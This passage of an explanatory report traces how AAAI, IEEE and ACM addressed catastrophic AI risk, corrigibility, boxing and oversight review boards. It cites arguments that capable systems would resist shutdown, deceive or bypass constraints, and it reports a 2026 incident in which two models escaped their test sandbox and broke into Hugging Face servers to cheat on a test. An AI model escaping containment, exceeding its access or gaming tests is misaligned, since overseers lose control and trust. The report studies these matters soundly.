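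Another difficulty concerned machines that modify themselves. A result descended from the logician Kurt Gödel's work prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from being used, in the obvious way, to prove that another system of similar strength is reliable. This makes it hard for each version of a machine to prove that the next one is safe. Russell and his co-authors left open whether anyone could solve this problem.

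AAAI's magazine had thus published a direct argument about loss of control, a subject the 2009 chairs had said they were comfortable about without giving an argument. The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since a system could resist being switched off without ever improving itself. It is weaker as evidence about real machines, because those of 2015 did not pursue tasks in the general, calculating way it assumes. The authors asked for experiments on simple systems that display the behaviour.

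Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted the 2009 report selectively. They included the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion but replaced its scepticism about large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis, then resumed the quotation at its call for more research. Readers of AI Magazine would have learned that the panel supported this kind of research, but not that it had doubted the danger the article discussed.

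They also quoted Horvitz's memo with slightly different wording from Microsoft's copy. In their quotation, he asks how research might address "the possibility" of a dangerous superintelligence, while Microsoft's copy has "concerns about" one. Horvitz seems to have revised the sentence at some point, and the memo is careful enough that the change may have been deliberate.

### Dietterich's presidential address

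Dietterich gave his presidential address at AAAI's 2016 conference in Phoenix, and AI Magazine published it in 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for the high-stakes jobs that companies and governments wanted to give it. His examples were self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated share trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons.

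Dietterich said that such systems must withstand operator errors, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and things those models omit. Badly specified goals are the item closest to what researchers now call alignment. He used the airport example again to explain them, but focused the address on errors and omissions in models.

For the uncertainties that a system knows about, one of his suggestions was to maximise conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5 percent, instead of the average over all outcomes. Mathematically, this is equivalent to planning against an opponent who can alter the probabilities in the planner's model within limits. The resulting plan is more cautious and should suffer less if the model is somewhat wrong.

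To handle things that the model omits, he proposed a detector that compares each new input with the training examples and withholds an answer when the input looks too unfamiliar. He also recommended using several methods at once. For example, SATzilla, a program for logic problems that chooses among a range of solvers, solved 92 percent of a test set within the time limit, compared with 80 percent for the best of the three single solvers shown.

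All of this is ordinary engineering research, but the section on weapons is more political. Dietterich wanted no autonomous weapons on the battlefield until researchers could give strong guarantees about the combined system of people and robots, and he thought a treaty banning offensive ones would be "a safer course for humanity". He offered this recommendation as his own view, not AAAI's. Citing other analysts, he warned that a flaw copied across a robot force could be devastating. So he was willing to discuss very large harms, and even to propose a ban, when he could point to a technology that armies might soon use.

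The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the work. It recommended $200,000 for Thomas Dietterich's project on detecting and explaining anomalies, according to *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016). People who feared superintelligence and people who doubted it could evidently want the same research, so the grant is little evidence for either view.

### The reports of the One Hundred Year Study

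The first AI100 panel did assess the long-term risk, in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin led the 17-member panel. At least four people from the 2009 panel were involved. Milind Tambe was an author, and Barbara Grosz, Horvitz and Mitchell sat on the standing committee that set the panel's terms.

The committee had asked the panel about life in a typical North American city up to 2030. That scope excluded military uses and gave the panel little reason to discuss loss of control. The panel nevertheless found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. It also warned that public fear could slow AI development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on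 safety.

Those claims about the near future were modest and well supported. The panel noted that AI systems were specialised and that each application took years of separate research, much as Dietterich had told New Scientist in 2009. But in its overview it also wrote, without giving an argument, that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The panellists at the 2009 briefing had all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, so this was a stronger denial than theirs, unless the phrase referred only to robots like those in films.

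Etzioni, one of the 17, argued against alarm in MIT Technology Review that same month. He counted superintelligence as a potential risk but thought the data did not support predictions that it was near (Etzioni 2016). Russell and Dafoe published a reply. The AI100 report was therefore a poor guide to what AAAI's leading members agreed on, since Russell, one of the best known, was arguing with one of its authors a few weeks later.

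Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the next panel, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) in September 2021. The report again had 17 authors, and it answered 14 questions, several about the dangers of AI. When Brown University (2021) announced the report, it gave algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception as examples of the risks. Existing systems could already cause both harms.

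The third panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026. Wooldridge had signed the 2015 open letter. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main findings. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Another is that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be in 2026. The panel attributed the main advances in generative AI to scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and computing power. This weakens the 2016 panel's picture of AI as separate applications that each need years of research.

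Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a newspaper account of the report, gives an example of what had changed. In July 2026, without being told to, two OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae, they were trying to cheat on the test.

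The phrase about science fiction, from the study that Horvitz founded, reverses what he and Dietterich had written in January 2015. But none of the 12 findings mentions superintelligence or human extinction. The panel reported that some risks once considered fanciful had begun to appear, without predicting that the worst of them would happen.

### A change of position, or ordinary research?

Yolanda Gil and Selman led the *20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019). The roadmap refers readers to AI100 for a review of the state of the art and says it builds on that study. A research roadmap recommends what scientists should work on, so it can recommend work on safety without estimating how much danger there is.

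The proceedings of AAAI's 2015 workshop on AI and ethics include a paper by Tegmark on "friendly" AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had presented one of the institute's open problems at the workshop, and that Dietterich was there. Since 2018 AAAI and the ACM have jointly run a conference on AI, ethics and society, and AAAI's main conference has had special tracks for safe and robust AI and for alignment. AAAI has also adopted a code of professional ethics, which sets duties but does not estimate risks.

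One argument that AAAI changed its position in practice is that the subject became much more respectable. In 2009 a subgroup of the panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2015 AAAI's magazine published an explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off, and Soares presented his institute's work at an AAAI workshop. AAAI also gave the subject a conference track, which suggests that it considered the problem real.

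The 2009 panel had asked for most of this work even though it doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, so researchers who carried out its recommendations were not contradicting it. Reviewers can accept a paper on corrigible machines because they think its method is sound and its question interesting, even if they disagree about whether an uncorrigible machine is likely to destroy anything.

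The second reading, that AAAI absorbed safety as ordinary research, therefore fits the evidence better. Attention to long-term risk rose a great deal, but the only estimates of it came from individuals and Stanford's panels, and those were still low in 2015 and 2016. In 2020, the closest thing to an AAAI position on loss of control was still the chairs' summary of 2009, which the council does not seem to have adopted.

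## What has the IEEE said about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence?

IEEE addressed AGI and superintelligence in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a series of reports on the ethics of AI. The 2016 and 2017 drafts had a chapter on keeping such systems safe, while AAAI was leaving the subject to individual researchers. IEEE omitted the chapter from the first edition in 2019. The standards that grew out of the same project mostly deal with nearer problems, such as privacy, bias and transparency.

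### Who wrote the chapter

The reports came from a programme of the IEEE Standards Association, the part of IEEE that develops technical standards. The programme formally began in April 2016 under the supervision of the association's Standards Board (IEEE 2018). Eight months later it published its first draft, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), and invited public comment by March 2017. More than a hundred people had contributed, most of them from North America and Europe, with one committee for each of the eight chapters.

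Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee responsible for the fourth chapter, "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Mallah directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute and worked for a software company, Cambridge Semantics. The other four members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley; Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher at the University of Louisville; and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–2009.

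Both chairs and at least one other member came from organisations that already took the dangers of superintelligence seriously. The committee repeatedly cited Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, along with work by Christiano and Yampolskiy. The chapter is therefore a good guide to what worried researchers wanted from AI developers in 2016, but a poor one to the opinions of IEEE's members at the time, over 400,000 people who mostly worked on other things.

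Selman's presence on the committee list is harder to interpret. In 2009 he and Eric Horvitz had reported their panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control, but this committee treated loss of control as a problem to prepare for. IEEE cautioned that being listed showed only membership, and that members might not have reached a final consensus on the text. Selman had also supported safety research in 2009, so he could have joined without changing his mind about how likely loss of control was.

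Other people from AAAI worked elsewhere in the programme. Francesca Rossi sat on its executive committee and co-chaired the committee on building human values into AI systems. Horvitz and Stuart Russell were on the autonomous weapons committee, which Mallah also chaired.

### Why the committee was worried

The committee's first argument was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. Designers may specify an AI system's objective, such as a score to maximise, wrongly or imprecisely. A weak system with a bad objective does little damage, but a stronger one might take control of the mechanism that awards its score, fail when its surroundings differ from those it was trained in, or try out harmful actions to learn from them. IEEE cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper from the same year, for these three examples.

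The committee also repeated the argument, which also appears in Russell and his co-authors' article in AAAI's magazine, that very capable systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. It added that this tendency would appear by default "unless the objective function explicitly disincentivizes these strategies". If designers can easily write an objective that penalises grabbing resources, they can fix the problem. The committee expected the problem to get worse as systems became more capable, but it had no experiments to show how hard the fix would be.

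Its second argument was that developers may not be able to add safety at the end. The committee compared AI development with natural selection, which produced brains by hill climbing (keeping small changes that work better and discarding those that don't). Brains are intelligent but very hard to understand, and re-engineering one so that people could trust it with unchecked power would be a formidable job. The committee also imagined the opposite extreme, perfectly rational systems that people could fully understand, and expected real AI to fall somewhere between the two. The large language models of the following decade, which learn through huge numbers of small automatic adjustments, are closer to brains than to those fully understandable systems.

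The committee's other comparison was with the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character, which saved memory, instead of recording the text's length at the start. As a result, a careless program can copy a long text into a space that is too small and overwrite the memory beyond it. Attackers have exploited this weakness, called a buffer overflow, ever since. The committee argued that the designers could perhaps have avoided the problem if they had been thinking about security as well as memory.

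The dangerous choice in C is a good example of an early decision that became hard to reverse. It is less useful as a guide for AI researchers, because the danger is easy to spot only in hindsight, and researchers in 2016 had to guess which of their own choices would matter. The committee advised them to prefer methods that would produce systems people could easily align, but nobody knew for certain which methods those were.

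### Research, review boards and openness

The committee wanted research teams to put "significantly more effort" into safety as their systems became more capable. It listed five goals:

- work on concrete safety problems of the kind that researchers had begun to describe;
- make systems transparent, so that their operators can follow their reasoning;
- build secure environments for developing and testing systems that might be unsafe, a practice known as boxing;
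- make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar situations or a sudden jump in their own abilities;
- make systems corrigible, so that they accept being shut down or modified and, if necessary, help their operators to do it.

The first four would be useful for ordinary software too. Only corrigibility deals directly with loss of control. The committee took that concept from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues in the proceedings of an AAAI workshop.

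The committee wanted systems to be "safe by design", with boxes, tripwires and monitors as a second line of defence. It gave the example of a machine that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but cannot, because they have restricted what it can do. The committee considered this machine unsafe because its good behaviour depends on the restrictions holding. Relying on containment alone would therefore not meet the committee's standard, even if nothing had gone wrong.

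IEEE published a committee's recommendation that organisations with dangerous projects set up review boards like those in medicine and social science. Impartial experts from different fields would follow each project from the beginning. The developers and the board would agree in advance which events should trigger a special review. The committee suggested a review if a system greatly exceeds expectations, improves itself rapidly, or fails to be corrigible. It said Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had such boards.

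Choosing the triggers in advance is the most useful part of the proposal, because it is harder to explain away a warning sign after agreeing in writing that it is one. But the committee did not say what a board could do once a trigger occurred. The boards were to "support and oversee" researchers but had no explicit power to stop a project, and the organisation building the system would appoint them. Another committee, in its chapter of the same draft, wanted stronger supervision for consumer products. It proposed an independent, internationally coordinated body to check whether products met ethical criteria, and cited a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", named after the American drug regulator.

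The committee asked for designs that would turn out well even if the people building them were not especially virtuous. It also adopted a norm from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that people should develop such systems only for the benefit of all humanity. Bill Hibbard had criticised the AAAI panel in 2010 for overlooking what the owners of obedient machines would do with them, and the committee at least recognised this problem. But it offered no method for producing such designs and no way to enforce the norm.

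The committee wanted scientists to share safety problems and tools freely across companies and countries, and to be able to report a team that neglected good practice without fear of retribution. But it thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut" for research that makes systems more powerful, because disclosure also carries risks.

### How capable, and how soon?

The committee wrote that future systems may change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed". It gave no date for AGI and no probability of disaster. It set no upper limit on what AI could do and did not explicitly warn researchers against assuming one, but it implied some caution by asking them to plan for unexpected and rapid gains in ability.

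The IEEE draft gave readers instructions, whereas the AAAI panel's summary had mostly offered reassurance. In 2009 one of the panel's subgroups wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and the outcomes it had discussed included an intelligence explosion. In 2016 the IEEE committee listed rapid self-improvement as an event for which a laboratory should have a procedure ready. The two positions are compatible, because an organisation can prepare for an event it doesn't expect.

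The second draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, released in late 2017, kept the chapter. An outline of the draft by the website Explore AI Ethics (2017) lists it fourth, under the same title. The chapter's first technical issue was again the danger of growing capability, in plainer wording. In 2016 the committee had measured capability partly by how complex an objective a system could optimise, while the 2017 version referred to greater autonomy across a wider variety of domains. The draft's executive summary still called the proposals "Candidate Recommendations", the term the programme had chosen in 2016 to avoid implying that they were final.

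### The first edition of 2019

The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has eleven chapters, none of them about AGI or superintelligence. IEEE explained in the acknowledgements that its committees on AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (which includes virtual reality) were still working on chapters that it could not include "for timing reasons". It thanked Bourgon and Mallah, who still led the AGI committee, and said the three chapters could appear in a later version or another IEEE publication once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

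The explanation may well be true, since the chapter on extended reality, not an especially controversial subject, also missed the deadline. But the AGI chapter had been in the document's first draft in 2016, and chapters on well-being, policy, classical ethics and emotion in computing, which were not among the eight in that draft, were ready in time. The AGI chapter had evidently not finished its review, but IEEE did not say whether the reviewers were busy or disagreed, so the omission is not good evidence that it had rejected the committee's concerns.

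The Institute's *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019), an article in IEEE's magazine for members, presented the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* as the likely key reference for educators, businesspeople, policymakers and technologists. According to the article, thousands of experts around the world had given feedback over three years. Anyone who took the book to be IEEE's full treatment of AI ethics would have found no discussion in its chapters of corrigible machines or of review boards for projects to build superintelligence.

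Some passages in the first edition address related issues. Its summary of concerns includes threats to critical infrastructure and possible long-term harm to societal well-being. One of its eight general principles requires the creators of AI systems to guard against all potential misuses and risks. In the summary of its legal recommendations, IEEE also asks governments and industry to identify decisions they should never delegate to machines, and to adopt rules that keep those decisions under effective human control.

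That last recommendation is about people handing over too much authority, which a government can solve by keeping the decision for itself. The drafts had dealt with a further problem, in which people want to take back a task they have delegated and the system resists.

### Whose views are they?

In 2016 IEEE described its draft as "not a position, or policy statement, or formal report", and said it was not a code of ethics or an IEEE standard either. The views in each chapter were those of the individuals who had written it. IEEE's general counsel, Eileen Lach, had read the entire draft and affirmed the importance of the programme's contribution to AI ethics, but this did not commit IEEE to the contents.

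The first edition's shorter disclaimer attributes the views to the authors and states that they do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position of IEEE or of the authors' institutions. IEEE also described the first edition as "distilling the consensus of its vast community of creators", a stronger claim than it had made for the draft, but that consensus is only among the people who took part. It would therefore have been wrong to report in 2017 that IEEE wanted review boards for superintelligence, or in 2019 that it had stopped wanting them.

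### The standards

The programme aimed partly to supply ideas for IEEE standards. Standards have more practical force than a report because companies can build to them and customers can demand them. By December 2016 IEEE had approved three standards projects. P7000 described a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system, P7001 covered the transparency of autonomous systems, and P7002 covered data privacy. The series later expanded to cover algorithmic bias and other subjects.

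None of these three is about loss of control. P7001 is somewhat relevant because operators who can see why a machine acted can correct it more easily, which is partly why the AGI committee had wanted transparency. A team that follows P7000 could also raise catastrophic harm as one of its ethical concerns. The closest match in the series is probably IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe limits the damage when a machine malfunctions, for instance by bringing a vehicle to a controlled stop. Malfunction is a different problem from a capable system that works properly and has a reason to prevent its operators from shutting it down.

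IEEE's process for approving standards helps explain the choice of subjects. A working group of volunteers writes a draft, and the Standards Association then forms a larger group of interested people to vote on it. At least 75 percent of that group must return a ballot, and at least 75 percent of those who vote yes or no must vote yes. The drafters must respond to objections and circulate any substantial changes for another vote. The Standards Board then checks that everyone followed the procedure.

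Under these rules, voters can easily attack a vague requirement. They can imagine how an inspector would check that a robot records the reasons for each action. But if a draft requires that a superintelligent system never resist shutdown, they can reasonably ask how anyone would test this on a machine that does not exist, and vote no until they get an answer. *Ethically Aligned Design* did not have to pass this kind of ballot, so it could discuss speculative dangers more freely.

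A standard on loss of control could still have testable requirements if it prescribed a process instead of a result, as P7000 does. A working group could write such a standard for the AGI committee's review boards. An inspector could check whether a company has a board, whether the board's triggers were chosen in advance, and whether the board met when one occurred. Passing such an inspection would not prove the company's systems safe, but hospitals already review medical experiments on much the same basis.

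### Official positions

IEEE's Board of Directors adopted a general position statement on AI in June 2019, soon after the first edition appeared. The statement was due to expire at the end of 2022 unless the board renewed it.

IEEE-USA, which speaks only for itself, was also linked to the programme through Philip Hall, co-chair of its new committee on AI policy. According to IEEE, Hall sat on the executive committee behind the 2016 draft. His membership did not commit IEEE-USA to any of the recommendations.

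We found no statement from IEEE's board or IEEE-USA in 2025 or 2026 on AGI, superintelligence or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). This is only weak evidence of indifference, because IEEE is reluctant to take positions on disputed questions.

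## What has the ACM said about catastrophic risk from AI?

ACM's code of ethics sets out duties that would apply to anyone building a dangerous AI model, but it does not mention AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. Most of ACM's policy statements on AI concern biased decisions, invasions of privacy and other harms that existing systems can cause. The clearest exception is an October 2025 brief on AI agents, in which ACM's European policy committee discussed how agents could escape human control.

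### The code of ethics

ACM's governing council adopted the current code of ethics on 22 June 2018, replacing a version from 1992. The code defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust" (ACM, 2018). Its examples include injury, the destruction of information, and damage to property or the environment. The list is open-ended, so an AI catastrophe would count as harm, although the examples are all more ordinary.

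Under principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", computing professionals should carefully analyse the "emergent properties" of systems, meaning behaviour that arises from the system as a whole without being deliberately built in. They must also report signs of risk, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing, though ACM warns that misguided reports can also do harm.

Principle 2.5, on evaluating systems, is the only one that singles out machine learning. The ACM wants professionals to take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must either reassess it frequently as it changes in use or not deploy it. Taken literally, this requirement covers nearly every large AI model, because developers often discover abilities they had not predicted.

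Principle 3.7 concerns systems that become part of "the infrastructure of society". Leaders of the organisations that develop these systems should monitor how far society depends on them. Where no suitable standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops them. An article in Communications of the ACM on revising the code presented this principle as a call for deeper analysis of "emergent systems such as machine learning". The adopted text of 3.7 does not mention machine learning, so the article may describe an earlier draft.

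Suppose an ACM member is training a frontier model, and a test shows that it can break into the software that controls power stations. Under the code, she should report this to her employer and retest the model as it changes. If she still cannot predict what it will do, she should oppose its release. ACM also advises that when misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to build the system. If her managers release it anyway, she may take the evidence to the appropriate authorities, because the duty of confidentiality has an exception for violations of the law or the code. If electricity companies later come to rely on the model, her managers take on the extra duties of principle 3.7.

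The ACM code would be less helpful to a professional if she had no test result and only believed that a model had a 1 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe. ACM does not specify how likely a disaster must be before a professional should stop work. A member who resigned over that 1 percent and one who stayed to reduce it could both cite the code in their defence. ACM acknowledges this limit and says the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

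The rule about unpredictable risks also applies only to deployment, but a model can do damage before then. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were still being tested. The general duty to avoid harm also covers testing, but it gives developers much less specific guidance.

### What happens to a member who breaks the code

ACM can punish only its own members and those of its special interest groups. Under its procedures in August 2022, ACM normally required a complaint within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of its Committee on Professional Ethics decided whether to pursue the complaint. ACM's staff or committee members could then interview witnesses and consult specialists, and aimed to finish within six months.

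The possible penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. A member who disputed the recommended penalty could have a hearing before the council. Three quarters of all council members then had to agree that a violation had probably occurred and that the penalty was appropriate. ACM could instead offer a hearing before three council members, two of whom had to agree. The president decided appeals, a job ACM has since given to an Appeals Committee.

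These penalties would probably not deter an AI company. The company is not a member, and an engineer whom ACM expels can keep working, since nobody needs ACM's permission to train a model. ACM's chief executive and the committee chair could also decline any complaint, for instance because a government was already investigating, as one probably would be after a serious AI accident.

ACM also keeps its enforcement proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so a ruling on an AI developer might never become a public precedent. Some people want ACM to disclose more about the violations it finds, according to Communications of the ACM. The code is probably more useful to an engineer who wants to refuse an order, because she can tell her employer that her profession supports her.

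### Policy statements from 2017 to 2023

In early 2017 ACM's American policy committee, then called the US Public Policy Council, published seven principles for algorithms. According to ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*, the aim was to address harmful bias, which the committee's chair, Stuart Shapiro, said could occur "even with the best of intentions". *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), from ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), reports that the US and European committees issued a joint version that May.

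The seven principles are awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance (knowing where the data came from), auditability, and validation and testing. The US committee used them for years. ACM (2022) recommended them to the White House, which was revising the national plan for AI research. ACM also made a set of principles for algorithmic decisions central to its advice to the US standards institute, NIST, on managing AI risks.

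In October 2022 the two committees jointly published a longer list of nine principles (ACM, 2022). *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, with Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) as lead authors, mainly addresses automated decisions about jobs, credit, education, health care and criminal justice. The harms it covers include discrimination, unexplained errors, breaches of privacy and carbon emissions.

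Several of the recommendations would also make sense for a frontier model. Baeza-Yates and Matthews wanted independent checks on systems with a critical impact on human life. When a problem appears, they wanted the organisation responsible to state the circumstances in which it would suspend or shut down the technology. They wanted developers to provide evidence that a system is reliable instead of leaving users to trust it. They doubted that market forces would lead companies to weigh risks to society properly. But they were mostly concerned with unfair or mistaken decisions about people, and did not discuss systems that resist correction.

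ACM's Technology Policy Council publishes short bulletins called TechBriefs. ACM (2023) announced one on safer algorithmic systems that February, warning that algorithms could threaten "opportunity, liberty, and even life itself". ACM did not indicate how many people could die. It added that systems can be made safer but not perfectly safe.

On 27 June 2023 ACM issued principles for generative AI. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) attributes ACM's statements on the subject to the Technology Policy Council and the US and European committees. A law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, lists eight principles, on matters such as copyright, personal data, transparency and environmental impact. ACM also suggested that providers assess risks and consider ranking them on a scale from minimal to unacceptable. A regulator could put a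 model capable of causing a catastrophe in the unacceptable category.

Jeanna Matthews, who also worked on these principles, was thinking of more everyday dangers. In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), she contrasted risky uses with asking ChatGPT for a poem or for text that the user knows enough to check.

David Leslie and Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, wrote that summer's TechBrief on generative AI. According to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023), the brief called for regulation at every stage from design to deployment, controls proportionate to the "scope and scale" of the risks, and legal liability. These recommendations are fairly firm for a series that the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (Medsker, 2024) described as intended mainly to inform, not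 to advocate.

In October 2023 the US committee warned that nobody could reliably detect AI-generated text and images. ACM announced the statement as an expert contribution to "the moral panic over the use of generative AI". The statement was about software that claims to identify AI-generated material, though the phrase might sound like a dismissal of people who fear extinction.

### Advice to governments

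Medsker lists the US committee's submissions for the year to June 2024, which include advice on AI in drug development, copyright, election campaigns and the work of federal agencies. In October 2023 the committee also commented on the G7's Hiroshima Process principles, which concerned the most advanced AI systems. Judging by the titles, that submission is the most likely to deal with catastrophic risk. The committee held a webinar on lethal autonomous weapons, "Death by Algorithm", in April 2024.

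Medsker, who chaired the committee, said it had about 200 members and that its positions are not necessarily ACM's. According to AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026), the committee stressed in 2025 that AI systems must be explainable in order to be fair, a concern that goes back to the 2017 principles.

### The European brief of 2025

The European committee went further in its brief *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025). Agentic AI systems can set or refine plans and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, typically using large language models. The brief warned that these agents can change unpredictably, interact with each other and operate "beyond meaningful human control". If people give them poor objectives, they may take dangerous shortcuts, bypass constraints or act deceptively.

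This is close to the problem of badly specified goals, which Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated in 2015 with a speeding car. A car that follows its instructions too literally does not hide what it is doing, but if an agent can deceive people, they may not discover the problem in time to correct it.

ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) describes a chapter on how "self-optimizing technologies could escape human control". Gerhard Schimpf, a co-author, said that 15 years earlier people would have taken a prediction of such systems for science fiction. He added that autonomous machines in science fiction often bring about tragic endings, and that the technology and its risks "are realities".

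Schimpf did not say he expected such an ending. The other harms in the brief are on a smaller scale and include unemployment, concentrated markets, cyberattacks, disinformation, emotional dependence on AI companions and heavy use of resources. Self-optimisation is also broader than an intelligence explosion, since a system can improve its own performance without designing a more capable successor.

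The brief's main proposal is for regulators to supervise agents continuously. Jun Pang, another co-author, argued in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026) that the EU's AI Act is largely based on the assumption that regulators can understand and manage a system's behavior once they have approved it. He considered a single assessment inadequate because an agent may later meet other agents or do things that nobody anticipated during approval. Bellogín and his co-authors therefore recommended changes to the Act. The proposal is similar to principle 2.5 of the ACM's code, but it would be a legal requirement for companies, whereas ACM members follow the code as a matter of conscience.

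The warning about loss of control comes from the European committee, not from ACM's council or members, and the committee regards the brief as a starting point for debate.

| Document | Main harms | Extinction, loss of control or AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Principles on algorithmic transparency, 2017 | Bias | None found |
| Code of ethics, 2018 | Any significant and unjust harm | None |
| Principles for responsible algorithmic systems, 2022 | Discrimination, errors, loss of privacy, emissions | None |
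| Principles for generative AI, 2023 | High-risk uses, misuse of personal data, environmental damage | None found |
| TechBriefs on safer algorithms and generative AI, 2023 | Threats to opportunity, liberty and life | None found |
| Brief on agentic AI, 2025 | Deception, job losses, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control; none found on extinction or AGI |

A brief search found no ACM statement on superintelligence from 2025 or 2026, though one of the committees' many replies to governments may mention the subject.

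Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both warned of catastrophe. Newspapers often introduce them as winners of ACM's Turing Award, but they gave these warnings as individuals. Articles in ACM's magazine likewise express their writers' own views.

### Is ACM right to concentrate on present harms?

ACM's influence depends on its reputation for relying on evidence. Communications of the ACM describes the US committee's recommendations as based on science and free from vendor influence. An auditor can check whether a hiring program rejects more women than men, but nobody can run a comparable check on a forecast that AI will end civilisation. If the committee issued an alarming forecast that proved wrong, legislators might pay less attention to its findings on bias.

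The committee also has more expertise in present harms. Its subcommittees deal with privacy, security, voting and accessibility as well as AI, and its members can tell a legislator what records a system should keep. Its chair wrote in a blog post for ACM SIGAI that its mission is to help people make "technically informed decisions". Forecasting AGI is a different skill, and even the experts at the AAAI panel's 2009 briefing disagreed widely about when it might arrive.

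Medsker wrote that the committee seeks consensus and considers the diverse interests of ACM's members. Many of them could support a right to appeal a computer's decision, but they would be much less likely to agree on the probability of human extinction.

These are good reasons for ACM not to publish such a probability, but they are weaker reasons for avoiding the subject of loss of control. ACM's code of ethics requires extra care when professionals cannot predict a system's risks, so a lack of past catastrophes is not enough reason to avoid the subject. Whether an AI system can deceive its testers or evade a shutdown is also a technical question, and computer scientists are better qualified than legislators to answer it. If ACM does not address it, legislators will hear more from the companies that sell the systems.

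The remedies for present harms also do not fully cover the larger ones. An audit trail can reveal that a bank's software treated two similar customers differently. It is much less useful if a system behaves well only during testing, because the records will look fine until the behaviour changes.

ACM could address catastrophic risk from AI without first settling its members' disagreements. A TechBrief could describe how people might lose control of an AI system, what experiments have found and where experts disagree, without the council taking a position on how likely a catastrophe is.

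## How did professional societies answer the public warnings of 2023?

Two open letters in the spring of 2023 drew wide public attention to catastrophic AI risk. Within four months, several professional societies or their leaders had published texts about the new AI systems. BCS rejected the warnings most directly, stating that AI does not threaten humanity's existence. The AAAI presidents did not mention extinction, and societies in continental Europe and Japan mostly wrote about other issues, such as Europe's dependence on American companies.

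### The two warnings

The first warning, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and liability for harm. They asked whether society should risk "loss of control of our civilization". By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed.

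The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence published on 30 May. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. The center, a non-profit, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and to show how many of them did.

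Goudarzi (2023) called the sentence "yet another warning", but unlike the pause letter, it did not require the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to stop anything, so they could sign it. A society could therefore reject a pause as unworkable and still accept that extinction was a serious risk. It could also support a pause because of disinformation or job losses, which the pause letter mentioned, without believing that AI might kill everyone.

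### The AAAI presidents' letter

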